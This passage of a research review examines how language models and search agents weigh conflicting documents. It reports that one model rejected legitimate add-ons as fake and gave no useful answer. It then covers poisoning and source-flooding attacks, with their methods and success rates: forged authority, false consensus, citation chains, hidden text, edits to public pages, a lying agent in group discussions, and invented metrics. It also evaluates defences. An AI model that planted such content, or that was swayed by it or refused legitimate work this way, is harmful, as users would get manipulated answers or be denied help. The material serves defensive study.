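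A statement's position, by contrast, had no consistent effect across models. Qwen2.5 32B generally favoured the second and third statements over the first, while Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first. Several models strongly preferred the last statement when it came near the end of the whole text. Some models also avoided the invented name "Zequarith" as an answer, for no evident reason.

In shorter prompts, the first document often has an advantage. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, estimated how much each document contributed to an answer by adding and removing documents in every combination. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised documents about different people or things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the total contribution, compared with an even share of about a third. Naphade also found an advantage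 for whatever came first, but it was only 3.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

The position that gets the most weight depends on the model and the layout, so an agent's designer can't correct for position by always putting the best document first. Running the same question with the documents in several orders would at least show when the answer depends on their order.

The models in Kurfalı and Östling's study seldom mentioned that the text contradicted itself. On average, 82.6% of their replies named one answer, 14.2% named more than one, and 3.1% declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. However, the larger commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, consistently pointed out the contradiction in a trial with 50 texts. In *Conflict Blindness*, Kurfalı (2026) uses the title phrase for an answer that one part of the context supports but that omits incompatible evidence from another part.

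Newer models still often fail to mention conflicts between documents. A follow-up by Östling and Kurfalı, *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), put two conflicting names into collections of news articles and tested 12 models, including some from the GPT-5 family. With about 1,000 words of text, nearly every reply gave one name without mentioning the other. The prompt asked for "only the full name", which discourages comment, but the researchers dropped that instruction in some tests and the models still left most conflicts unmentioned.

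The language of an article also affected which name models chose. They tended to pass over names in Russian when the competing article was in another language, even though they could find Russian names when there was no competing article. They also tended to favour articles in the language of the question. A model may therefore choose a wrong report in the user's language over a correct one in a local language.

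Language models seem able to detect more conflicts than they report. Yang and colleagues could tell from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B whether its documents conflicted. The models Naphade tested identified the conflict about 90% of the time when asked which side each document took. The failure to report conflicts seems to arise later, when the model chooses an answer, so a system could ask about conflicts in a separate step before asking the main question.

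A model that detects a conflict must still resolve it. On Yang and colleagues' questions with planted misinformation, GPT-5 chose the correct answer 61.5% of the time, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 54.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.6%. These were leading models in 2025, and the questions averaged fewer than three documents each.

### Trust in familiar publishers

Real documents come from publishers the model may know from its training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on articles with essentially the same content under the names of different outlets, and found strong preferences for some outlets, especially in the larger models. In a second test, the models chose among three real articles on each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names without changing the articles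 shifted the choices noticeably. The models chose right-leaning articles more often when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes made the skew worse.

Some of these preferences are reasonable, because an agent should give a medical journal extra weight on medicine. The models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, and 19% when it was computer vision. But the preferences also depended partly on how a source's name was written. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it was identified by its full name, and in 53% when it was identified by its social media handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by imitating a trusted name.

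*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found similar preferences in 12 agents, most of them newer, that searched the live web for products, hotels and research papers. It examined pairs of items where one met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the agent selected only one of them. When the worse item came from a site the agent favoured and the better one from a site it disfavoured, the typical agent selected the worse item 68% of the time. It did so 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

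Song and colleagues studied agents that were choosing items rather than settling factual disputes. The agents' preference for well-known sites can be reasonable when other details are missing, and it weakened when the researchers supplied those details. In factual disputes, the same preference would probably put a correct claim on an obscure site at a disadvantage. It would also help guard against planted claims on obscure sites, although whoever planted a claim could overcome some of that disadvantage by repeating it.

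### When other agents supply the evidence

Some systems divide a task among several agents, each of which reads different material and reports to the others, so the reports become the documents the agents must weigh. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such groups recover a fact that no member knows alone, and how much damage one liar does.

Each of the 120 stories follows an object as people move it around. In one, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and then back to the pantry. Five agents play the characters. None sees every move, but together they see enough to work out where the turnip ends up. Two of them, Hannah and Lucas, see the last move.

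Each agent judges the final location alone, then again after reading everyone's testimony and after each of three rounds of discussion. The researchers ran every story twice with each of three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.5), once with everyone telling the truth and once with one of the two witnesses to the last move lying. For instance, Hannah falsely says the turnip was later moved back to the bottle. A run succeeds if at least three of the four other agents name the true location at the end.

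When all the agents were honest, 99 of the 360 runs ended without a majority choosing the true location, mostly because the agents couldn't agree on any location. When one agent lied, 309 runs ended without a majority for the true location, and in about half of those a majority chose the false one.

About 85% of this gap appeared once the agents had read the testimony, before any discussion. Before they read it, no group in either version had a majority for the truth. Discussion then strengthened whatever direction the group had taken. It raised the share of honest runs with a majority for the truth by 10.8 percentage points, and the share of deceived runs with a majority for the false location by 15.8 percentage points.

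During the discussion, the three agents who hadn't seen the last move mentioned the two witnesses' testimony about equally often, but they came to endorse the liar's location in 70.7% of their statements and the honest witness's in only 25.4%.

The failures are partly explained by the fact that Hannah's story contradicts nobody. If the turnip really had moved once more after Lucas left, both witnesses would be telling the truth, so an agent with no reason to suspect a lie could sensibly accept her account. Invented extra moves also did more damage than the other lies, which misstated when a witness had been present or had received a report, and this fits the explanation. The 309 failures are therefore less evidence of poor reasoning than of how much a group depends on a few witnesses whose accounts nobody else can check. The researchers also set the models to use little or no reasoning, which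 may have made the groups easier to deceive.

False testimony still misled groups after the liar left. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion. A majority still reached the truth in 93 of 120 groups when the witness left without testifying, but in only 37 when it had first made a false statement. The honest agents kept repeating the claim to one another, much as the followers in Goldman's example repeat their guru, and each repetition could look like further support.

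The group became more cautious when three agents who had seen nothing joined the discussion. Majorities for the false location fell by 90%, but majorities for the true location also became rarer. Adding such agents is worthwhile only where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse situation, in which one agent knows the answer and everyone else is wrong. The agent first answers a multiple-choice question alone. It then reads a conversation in which the other agents all support the same false answer, and answers again. In some tests the others simply agree. In others they play roles, with one inventing supporting details, one posing as an expert, and one raising doubts before agreeing. The researchers also checked whether the false answer lasted by giving the agent only a summary of the conversation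 and asking again.

The table shows the share of initially correct answers that five of the 13 models abandoned.

| Model | Others simply agree | Others play parts | Others simply agree, summary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 31.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 35.2% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.3% | 49.1% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.0% | 68.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 99.5% | 85.1% |

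The summaries matter for search agents, which often condense their notes during a long task. Summarizing made the false answer somewhat less persuasive to most of these models. It made the answer more persuasive to Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because a summary can keep a conclusion while dropping the weak arguments behind it.

The study's figures for summaries of the role-playing conversations are hard to interpret. GPT-5 got 17.6% of answers wrong at the start and reportedly abandoned only 1.7% of its correct answers in that test. Its total error rate should therefore be at most 19%, but the reported rate is 39.3%.

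Xu and colleagues attribute the errors to social influence, but their conversations also repeat the false answer many times. Hu and Qu's results suggest that much of the effect might remain if the same sentences appeared without speakers. This objection applies less to Yan and colleagues' design, because the false story starts with a single witness and an honest witness contradicts it.

In Xu and colleagues' tests, further training combined with prompts telling the agent to scrutinise its sources reduced the effect by 74.4% on average. But all the outside claims in the main tests were false, so an agent could score well by never changing its answer. A better test would mix true and false corrections, and count both the false ones the agent accepts and the true ones it rejects.

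## Source flooding against search agents

In those experiments, the researchers chose which documents the language models read. A search agent finds its own, so an attacker must first get pages into its search results, and the agent may then find other pages that contradict them. Tests of such attacks differ in how much control they give the attacker over what the agent reads, so their success rates mean little unless the reader knows how much control that was.

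### What the attacker controls

Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks on systems that answer questions using web searches, and of defences against those attacks. In 23 of the studies, the attacker can publish new pages. The attacker can edit existing popular pages in only three, and can insert entries directly into the search results in two.

Four recent tests cover all three abilities. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents SearchGEO, which measures how often planted pages get an agent to recommend a product or service. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025, not the team behind the bookstore study) tests what a single unreliable page can do. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies WARP, an attack that adds text to pages the public can edit or comment on.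 Luo and colleagues ran the fourth test at Peking University.

| Test | What the attacker adds | Other evidence | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, SearchGEO | one to three of the ten results for the question | the remaining real results | the answer recommends the attacker's product or service |
| Dong and colleagues, SafeSearch | one extra result in the first search | five real results and any later searches | the answer contains the harm the testers aimed for |
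| Zhang and colleagues, WARP | a short text on an existing page | everything else the agent retrieves | the report names something the attacker invented |
| Luo and colleagues, Peking University | three new pages | 6 or 18 genuine pages on the same kind of product | the agent's first choice is the attacker's product |

In SearchGEO and SafeSearch, the planted pages always reach the agent, so the success rates don't reflect how hard it is to rank well in a real search engine. If an attacker's pages turned up for one user in ten, a 70% success rate would mean that 7% of users got the attacker's answer. The attacker in SearchGEO also can't see or change the agent's instructions, and doesn't control government sites, university sites or Wikipedia.

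### False authority, false agreement and false citation

SearchGEO has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which supplements help with type 2 diabetes. For each question, the attacker wants the agent to recommend a particular invented brand. SearchGEO tested each of 13 models on every question seven times, once with ordinary search results and six times with planted ones, for 308 cases per model. With ordinary results, no model recommended the invented brand.

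Three of the six attacks imitate evidence that people often have good reason to trust. Forged authority uses a page that seems to come from an expert institution. False consensus uses three pages of different kinds that agree without mentioning one another. In a citation chain, a review cites an authoritative-looking page, and a forum thread cites both. The table shows how often these three attacks succeeded against eight of the models, and the overall success rate of all six attacks against each model.

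| Model | All six attacks | Forged authority | False consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
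| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 13 models | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

The other three attacks hide the claim in text that human visitors don't see, or put it in the search snippet but not on the page. They succeeded 0.3% to 2.4% of the time on average. They make up half of the attacks on each model, so the overall rates understate the danger from false evidence. The three attacks in the table succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash 55% of the time on average.

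Gemini 3 Flash resisted hidden commands better than hidden claims. It recommended the brand in 2.3% of cases when the hidden text told it to, and in 18.2% when the hidden text read like a research finding. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training has taught models to refuse suspicious instructions, which false evidence doesn't contain.

A citation chain contains less evidence than it seems to, because the review and the forum thread only repeat the first page's claim, like the followers of Goldman's guru. Yet the chain was the most successful attack on average. It worked best on consumer technology questions, succeeding 66% of the time, compared with 42% for law, 23% for health and 18% for finance.

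The models that resisted best did so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged planted pages as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the other pages. GPT-5.4 mini made only 1.36 searches per question, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied more on knowledge from training. DeepSeek V4 Pro made 4.9 searches per question, the most of any model, and 9.1% of the attacks on it still succeeded.

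Claude Sonnet had no failures in 264 attacks, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Newer models than these 13 are already in use, and a newer model isn't necessarily safer. Gemini 3.5 Flash was misled by fewer attacks overall than Gemini 3 Flash, but by more citation chains. In the Peking University experiment, which used newer Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models, a different kind of false evidence still misled two of the three fairly often.

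### Answers that shift without recommending the brand

An attack can fail by SearchGEO's main measure and still change the answer. A language model scored each answer from 0, if it matched a reference answer, to 1, if it fully adopted the attacker's claim. Chen and colleagues compared this score with the tested model's score on the same question without planted pages. If the score rose by at least 0.3 but the answer didn't recommend the brand, they counted it as a silent shift.

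Silent shifts occurred in 54 of the 359 failed citation chains (15.0%), compared with 9.6% for forged authority and 8.8% for false consensus. Together with the 213 successful citation chains, these 54 make up 47% of all those tested.

Some silent shifts are probably ordinary variation between two runs, since they also occurred in about 2.5% of failed hidden-text attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was only slightly higher, with eight silent shifts in 264 attacks (about 3%).

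Asking a model to review its own answer seems unlikely to catch these attacks. On the consumer technology questions, Chen and colleagues had each model rate from 0 to 1 how credible its own answers looked, and had GPT-5.4 mini rate the same answers. Neither rater was told whether an attack had taken place. After successful attacks, the models gave their own answers an average of 0.61, while GPT-5.4 mini gave them 0.30. After failed attacks, the averages were close, at 0.80 and 0.75, so the larger gap after successful attacks isn't simply due to the models giving higher ratings in general.

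GPT-5.4 mini, one of the models tested, also wrote the planted pages and judged whether each attack succeeded. This doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same verdict in every case sampled, and replacing a sample of the planted pages with ones Claude wrote changed at most one of GPT-5.4 mini's 308 results.

### Repeated copies and distinct sources

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted pages, using only Gemini 3 Flash. False consensus succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Citation chains followed the same pattern. But the success rate stayed roughly flat when they planted one, two or three copies of the same forged-authority page. They conclude that the diversity of sources, rather than repetition, drives success.

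Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, found that all 13 of their models switched sides when a social media user's table appeared twice. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

- **The balance of evidence.** In Schuster and colleagues' test, a second copy made the count two tables against one. In SearchGEO, three copies still faced seven real results.
- **Prior knowledge.** Schuster and colleagues' questions were about fictional things, whereas in SearchGEO the attacker's unknown brand competed with products that the model probably knew.
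- **What counts as an effect.** Schuster and colleagues measured the probability of each of two options, so even a small push was visible. SearchGEO counts only outright recommendations, so a push that falls short of one has no effect on the success rate.
- **The models and the task.** Gemini 3 Flash is a newer commercial model, and it could search again before writing an answer in its own words, while Schuster and colleagues' open-weight models had to choose at once.

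SearchGEO compared copies of a forged-authority page with distinct pages from a different attack, false consensus. A single false-consensus page succeeded 39% of the time, while the single forged-authority page succeeded 27% of the time in the main test. SearchGEO didn't test three copies of a false-consensus page, so its experiment can't separate the effect of distinct sources from the effect of the kind of page.

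Schuster and colleagues did make that comparison with identical text, and a copy from a second user influenced their models only slightly more than another copy from the first user.

Both results could be true. Repetition may matter most when a model has little other information, and apparent independence may matter more when it has prior knowledge and many real results to weigh. Naphade's experiment fits this explanation, because repetition had less influence once the model had seen a document on each side.

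Deleting near-duplicates would therefore help models like those Schuster and colleagues tested, but it would not stop the false consensus attack. The three pages in that attack look distinct but share one author, so they are no better evidence than three copies of one page.

### A defence prompt, and a model that rejected too much

Chen and colleagues tried a defence prompt on three of the more vulnerable models. It told the agent to rank sources by quality, treat all web content as potentially hostile, and accept a claim only if two or three independent sources supported it. The attack's overall success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7.

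The prompt reduced the success rate of false consensus attacks against all three models, including from 72.7% to 54.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, even though these attacks seem designed to satisfy a demand for several sources. It did not reduce the success rate of citation chains against Gemini 3 Flash, which went from 65.9% to 68.2%.

The software around the model also affects how often these attacks succeed. When the researchers ran the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with nearly default settings, the success rate of forged authority halved for DeepSeek V4 Flash but rose from 27.3% to 59.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. They did not establish why.

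A model can also get a low attack success rate by rejecting good options along with bad ones. Chen and colleagues checked for this by asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, the two most robust models in the main test, to recommend OpenClaw skills for ten high-stakes tasks. Skills are add-ons that a user installs to let an AI assistant do a particular job. Each model answered with ordinary search results and again with three planted pages that agreed on an invented skill.

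| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results: rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Ordinary results: gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Planted pages: recommended the invented skill | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 mini also supplied the command to install the invented skill every time. Of 18 invented skills, including those for two other assistants, it accepted 17 and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16. Its 0.8% in the main test was clearly a poor guide to how it would handle unfamiliar products, perhaps because it could no longer rely on brands it knew.

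Claude's problem seems narrower. It made no wrong rejections in three clean tests with another assistant and eight with ordinary developer tools. It also stopped rejecting OpenClaw when the task was only to read information, such as reporting flight prices instead of booking flights, but it still gave no useful answer in three of those four cases. These samples are small, but they show why a test of flooding should include correct claims that are new or obscure, because otherwise an agent that distrusts everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score.

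### One bad page among good ones

SafeSearch has 300 test cases that cover misinformation, biased content, advertising, harmful advice and hidden instructions. Dong and colleagues ran them on 17 models. Attack success rates ranged from 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could choose its own searches to 90.5% for GPT-4.1 mini when it answered from a single search.

One planted page did more damage in this study than three did in SearchGEO, partly because the researchers kept only cases in which planted content had already misled a small model, Qwen3 8B. The planted claims also concerned events after the models' training, so the models couldn't check them against memory. Most of the models were also older than SearchGEO's.

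Agents that read more were harder to mislead. The attack's success rate against GPT-4.1 mini was 90.5% with a single search. It fell only to about 75% when the model could make up to three searches, because it often stopped early. The rate was 49.9% when the model had to make all three, and 36.7% with nine. The planted page appeared only in the first search, so every further search diluted it. Pages planted in every search would be harder to dilute, and Luo and colleagues describe a study, *Breadcrumbing*, that found much higher success in that case.

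Reminding the agent that websites can be unreliable made little difference. Using GPT-4.1 mini as a separate filter cut the attack's success rate by about half, although the filter caught only 44% of the planted pages. The same model was easily misled when it answered questions itself, so it seems to judge a page better when that is its only task.

Dong and colleagues also looked at ordinary search results, with nothing planted for the test. In a sample of 8,933 high-ranking results, 4.3% came from content farms and similar low-quality sites. Turning on search reversed a small model's yes-or-no answer to 46 of 1,000 health questions, often towards accepting risky or unproven treatments. These pages may not be meant to deceive, but an agent that counts them as evidence can be misled much as it would be by deliberate flooding.

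### Pages that the public can edit

A flooder doesn't always need many pages, because research agents often retrieve the same few for different questions. Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Sites such as Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia supplied 17% to 23% of the pages these systems retrieved. Each system had at least 10 topics in which a page from one of these sites came up for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 product-comparison questions.

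Zhang and colleagues then simulated adding about 13 words to the most frequently retrieved page on each topic. They changed only what the agents received, not the real websites. The added text promoted something that doesn't exist, such as an invented restaurant.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the invented thing | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
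| Report named it, when the agent had retrieved the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the last row, 38% to 51%, as the share of reports that cite the attacker's text. Of all reports, 22% to 37% included the invented name. All three systems ran on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, so current models may do better.

The attack's success also varied widely by topic. A made-up roadside assistance service appeared in most reports whose agents had seen it, while a made-up cryptocurrency appeared in no more than 30%. For weight loss supplements, the agents relied mostly on other kinds of sites, and the attack never reached them.

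This attack undermines reliability scores for whole websites. Each commenter in a forum thread is a separate source, so a good record for the site or thread is weak evidence that a new comment is reliable. RA-RAG, which weights sources by their estimated reliability, would have to score individual commenters, most of whom have almost no record.

The defences that Zhang and colleagues tried have the usual drawback of excluding honest minority sources. Blocking eight sites that host user content stopped the attack and lowered report quality only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale, but the researchers warn that this scale barely measures the loss of first-hand experience. Filters that look for strange wording failed because the planted text was more fluent than genuine posts, so they would tend to remove the genuine posts instead.

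Such pages accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research. Zhang and colleagues didn't attack either system, since that would have meant publishing falsehoods on the real web. None of the 34 studies in Luo and colleagues' review carried out a full attack of this kind on a commercial research product. But after an early version of the WARP paper appeared, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements said that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through the forums' pages.

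### Changing what the agent compares

Luo and colleagues' experiment included a case in which flooding failed. They invented five products in each of 20 categories, such as portable power stations, and wrote genuine pages that made one product clearly the best. The attacker wanted the agent to choose the third-best. Over 3,520 runs, research agents built on Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 searched these pages in three rounds and named a top pick. With no attack and no defence, they always chose the best product.

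Three planted pages that praised the attacker's product as the best overall had almost no effect. The agents read them in every run and nearly always cited them, but chose the product in none of the runs with 18 genuine pages per category and in 6% of the runs with 6 genuine pages. SearchGEO's attacks often worked with at most three pages. An important difference may be that nobody else had written about SearchGEO's invented brands, while the genuine pages in this experiment covered the attacker's product and rated others above it.

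A second attack avoided that opposition. Its pages presented an invented performance measure as important and reported that the product led on it, without claiming that the product was the best overall. No genuine page mentioned the measure, so none contradicted the attacker's pages. The agents chose the attacker's product in 16% of runs with 18 genuine pages and 28% with 6, and nearly every report discussed the invented measure. An agent that looks only for contradictions between documents would miss this attack.

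The models used the measure differently. With 6 genuine pages, Qwen chose the attacker's product in 47.5% of runs, Kimi in 30.0% and DeepSeek in 7.5%. DeepSeek discussed the measure in every report but rarely based its ranking on it.

Luo and colleagues tested four defences against this attack. Three of them were injection detection, which discards pages that contain instructions for the agent; query anchoring, which drops follow-up searches that differ too much from the original question; and verification prompting, which tells the agent to rely only on claims that several independent sources support.

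The paper's own proposal, provenance tagging, records why the agent found each page. If the agent searches for a named concept that only one site has mentioned so far, it labels the new pages it finds as descending from a single source, and it is not allowed to base its conclusion on those pages alone. The reasoning is sound, because pages found by searching for a concept will all mention it, whether or not it matters. The table gives results for Qwen and DeepSeek, with each figure based on 160 runs.

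| Defence | Chose attacker's product, under attack | Chose best product, under attack | Chose best product, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Injection detection | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Query anchoring | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Verification prompting | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |

Verification prompting prevented more bad choices than any other defence, but largely by making the agents give no top pick, which they did in 12.5% of runs even without an attack. Under attack, agents using it also chose the best product less often than agents with no defence. Whether verification prompting is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong recommendation is than none.

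Provenance tagging did not have this drawback, but it prevented only 8 of the 32 bad choices. It took effect in just 21% of the attacked runs, partly because the agents often found the attacker's other pages in their first round of searches, before searching for the measure by name.

The benefit of tagging almost disappeared when the attacker mentioned the measure on two sites from the start. The attacker's product was the top pick in 18.8% of runs without tagging and 17.5% with it. Tagging counts websites, and one person can own two. Luo and colleagues suggest looking for stronger signs of independence, such as links between publishers, the history of each page and the date when a claim first appeared.

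## Voting over isolated documents and its limits

In most of the attacks described so far, the model read planted and genuine pages in one prompt, so a single planted page could affect how it used all the others. Another design has the model answer the question from each document separately and then combines the answers. Each planted document can then spoil only one answer, which lets researchers prove how many planted documents a system can withstand. RA-RAG also works this way, but the systems below mostly don't use its reliability estimates.

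### RobustRAG

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls this design isolate-then-aggregate. Its system, RobustRAG, normally treats each retrieved passage as its own group. The model answers from each group or replies "I don't know", and the system ignores any "I don't know" replies.

For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote, and a short calculation shows when the result is safe. Suppose a search returns ten documents and an attacker gets one planted document among them, which pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one. Of the nine genuine documents that remain, five give 1931, three give 1932 and one gives no answer. The planted document can bring 1932 up to four votes at most, so 1931 wins whatever the planted document contains. If the attacker plants two documents and the second pushes out the one that gave no answer,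 1932 can reach a 5–5 tie, and the guarantee is gone. In general, the leading answer among the genuine documents is certain to win if

its votes − the runner-up's votes > number of planted documents

If all the genuine documents agree, a vote over ten documents can withstand at most four planted ones, because the six genuine documents would outvote them. Five planted documents could tie the vote.

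This calculation requires knowing which documents are genuine, so researchers use it to evaluate a system on test questions, not to check a live answer. An agent can make a similar calculation if it assumes a limit on the number of planted documents. If at most two of its ten documents are planted and 1931 leads by three votes, 1931 must still lead among the genuine documents, even if both planted ones support it.

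Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings. One of RobustRAG's two solutions extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. If n documents give answers, it keeps only the keywords that appear in at least min(0.2n, 3) of them. The model then answers the question from those keywords, listed in alphabetical order, without the documents. With ten answers the threshold is two, so it takes two planted documents to introduce "Fuji" as the highest mountain. The model then has to choose between "Everest" and "Fuji". With only five answers, one planted document is enough.

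The other method suits longer answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and RobustRAG predicts each token from every document separately and adds up the probabilities. A planted document can add at most 1 to any token's total. If "1931" has a total of 6.2 from the genuine documents and "1932" has 2.1, one planted document can't reverse the order. When the lead is smaller than a set threshold, the system uses the token the model would predict without any documents. Planted text can't affect that prediction, but the prediction may be wrong if the model's training didn't cover the subject.

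When one of ten documents was planted, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions, but only 26–38% of questions with short free-text answers. With five planted, they could guarantee none. In simulated attacks, RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer at most 15% of the time, compared with 37–100% for plain RAG.

The system often did much better than its guarantee. On one question set, Mistral 7B with keyword voting was right 72% of the time under attack, although the guarantee covered only 38% of the questions. The guarantee is lower because it has to hold for the worst document anyone could write, and because the calculation stops without a guarantee if there are too many borderline keywords to check.

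Isolation works badly when no single document contains the whole answer. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) retested RobustRAG with one planted document in ten. The attacks succeeded 3% to 18% of the time on two question sets, but 19% to 40% of the time on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents. A likely reason is that a genuine document with half the facts produces "I don't know", while the planted one supplies a complete answer.

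Larger groups would help with such questions, but they reduce the number of votes. Ten documents in groups of three make only four groups, and two planted documents in different groups could corrupt half the votes.

### Finding the majority in embeddings

Instead of counting answers, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, look for a majority among embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, chosen so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Their system works in four steps:

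1. It forms every possible subset of n documents from the K retrieved ones and joins the embeddings in each subset into one long vector.
2. Around each subset's vector, it finds the smallest ball, measured by angle, that contains more than half of all the subsets.
3. It picks the subset with the smallest such ball and averages the embeddings of that subset's documents, with more weight on those closest to the question.
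4. The language model answers from this average instead of from the original text.

The idea is that the smallest ball should form around clean subsets, those with no planted document, as long as they are the majority. With ε planted documents, this requires

C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For ten documents, the condition gives these limits:

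| Documents per subset | All subsets | Planted documents tolerated | Clean subsets at that limit | Clean subsets with one more planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 45 | 2 | 28 | 21 |
| 3 | 120 | 1 | 84 | 56 |

Larger subsets tolerate fewer planted documents because each planted document contaminates every subset that includes it.

The paper's abstract reports 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate, which the text attributes to the MS-MARCO question set with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned. No single result in the main tables has both figures. The closest in the comparison with other defences is 68% accuracy and 1% attack success, with Vicuna 7B. The standard tests used eight documents and rounded 20% of that down to one, so the attacker controlled only 12.5% of them.

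A system that gives the attacker's answer less often can still be less accurate. PRA-RAG had a lower attack success rate than RobustRAG in all six comparisons, across two models and three question sets, but its accuracy was higher with Vicuna 7B and lower with Mistral 7B. On HotpotQA with Mistral, for example, PRA-RAG gave the attacker's answer 3% of the time, compared with 24% for RobustRAG, but gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 56%.

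A majority of clean subsets isn't enough. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues also assume that most clean subsets lie close together and that every subset with a planted document lies outside that cluster by some margin. They call this condition necessary, although they write in the main text that they don't assume strict geometric separation between clean and planted passages. An attacker could try to violate the condition by copying a genuine page about a factory and changing only the opening year, since the two pages would probably have very similar embeddings.

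The certificate also limits only the angle by which planted documents can shift the chosen embedding, and doesn't cover the answer itself. Under attack, the average limit ranged from about 0.8 to 2.3 radians, or 48 to 134 degrees. Two embeddings at 90 degrees have a similarity of zero, so many of these limits would allow the system to choose an unrelated text. Even a tight limit wouldn't guarantee the right year, because "1931" and "1932" can have nearly the same embedding.

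One of the paper's tests suggests that the system's success doesn't depend on the majority condition. When four of 20 documents are planted, 560 of the 1,140 possible subsets of three are clean, just under half, and only 28% of subsets of five are. The attacks still succeeded at most 3% of the time. The planted texts in these tests may have been easy to tell apart from the genuine ones, as Tan and colleagues' plot of the embeddings also indicates.

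RAGSentinel, Quan and colleagues' own system, relies on a similar assumption. It measures how each document changes a separate model's internal state just before that model answers the question, and subtracts the change common to all the documents. It then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the documents, and drops the documents that differ most from it. With one planted document in ten, attacks succeeded 3% to 11% of the time. With around four, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one. Quan and colleagues argue that a false claim leaves a trace in the model's internal state that rewording can't erase, but their proof doesn't show this. It assumes that planted documents are a minority and differ enough from the genuine ones, and they acknowledge that some false documents don't differ enough.

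### The largest consistent set

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) compares answers directly and also uses the search engine's ranking. The language model first answers from each document separately, and the system drops any document that yields "I don't know". A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, choosing the set with higher-ranked documents if there is a tie. The language model writes the final answer from that set.

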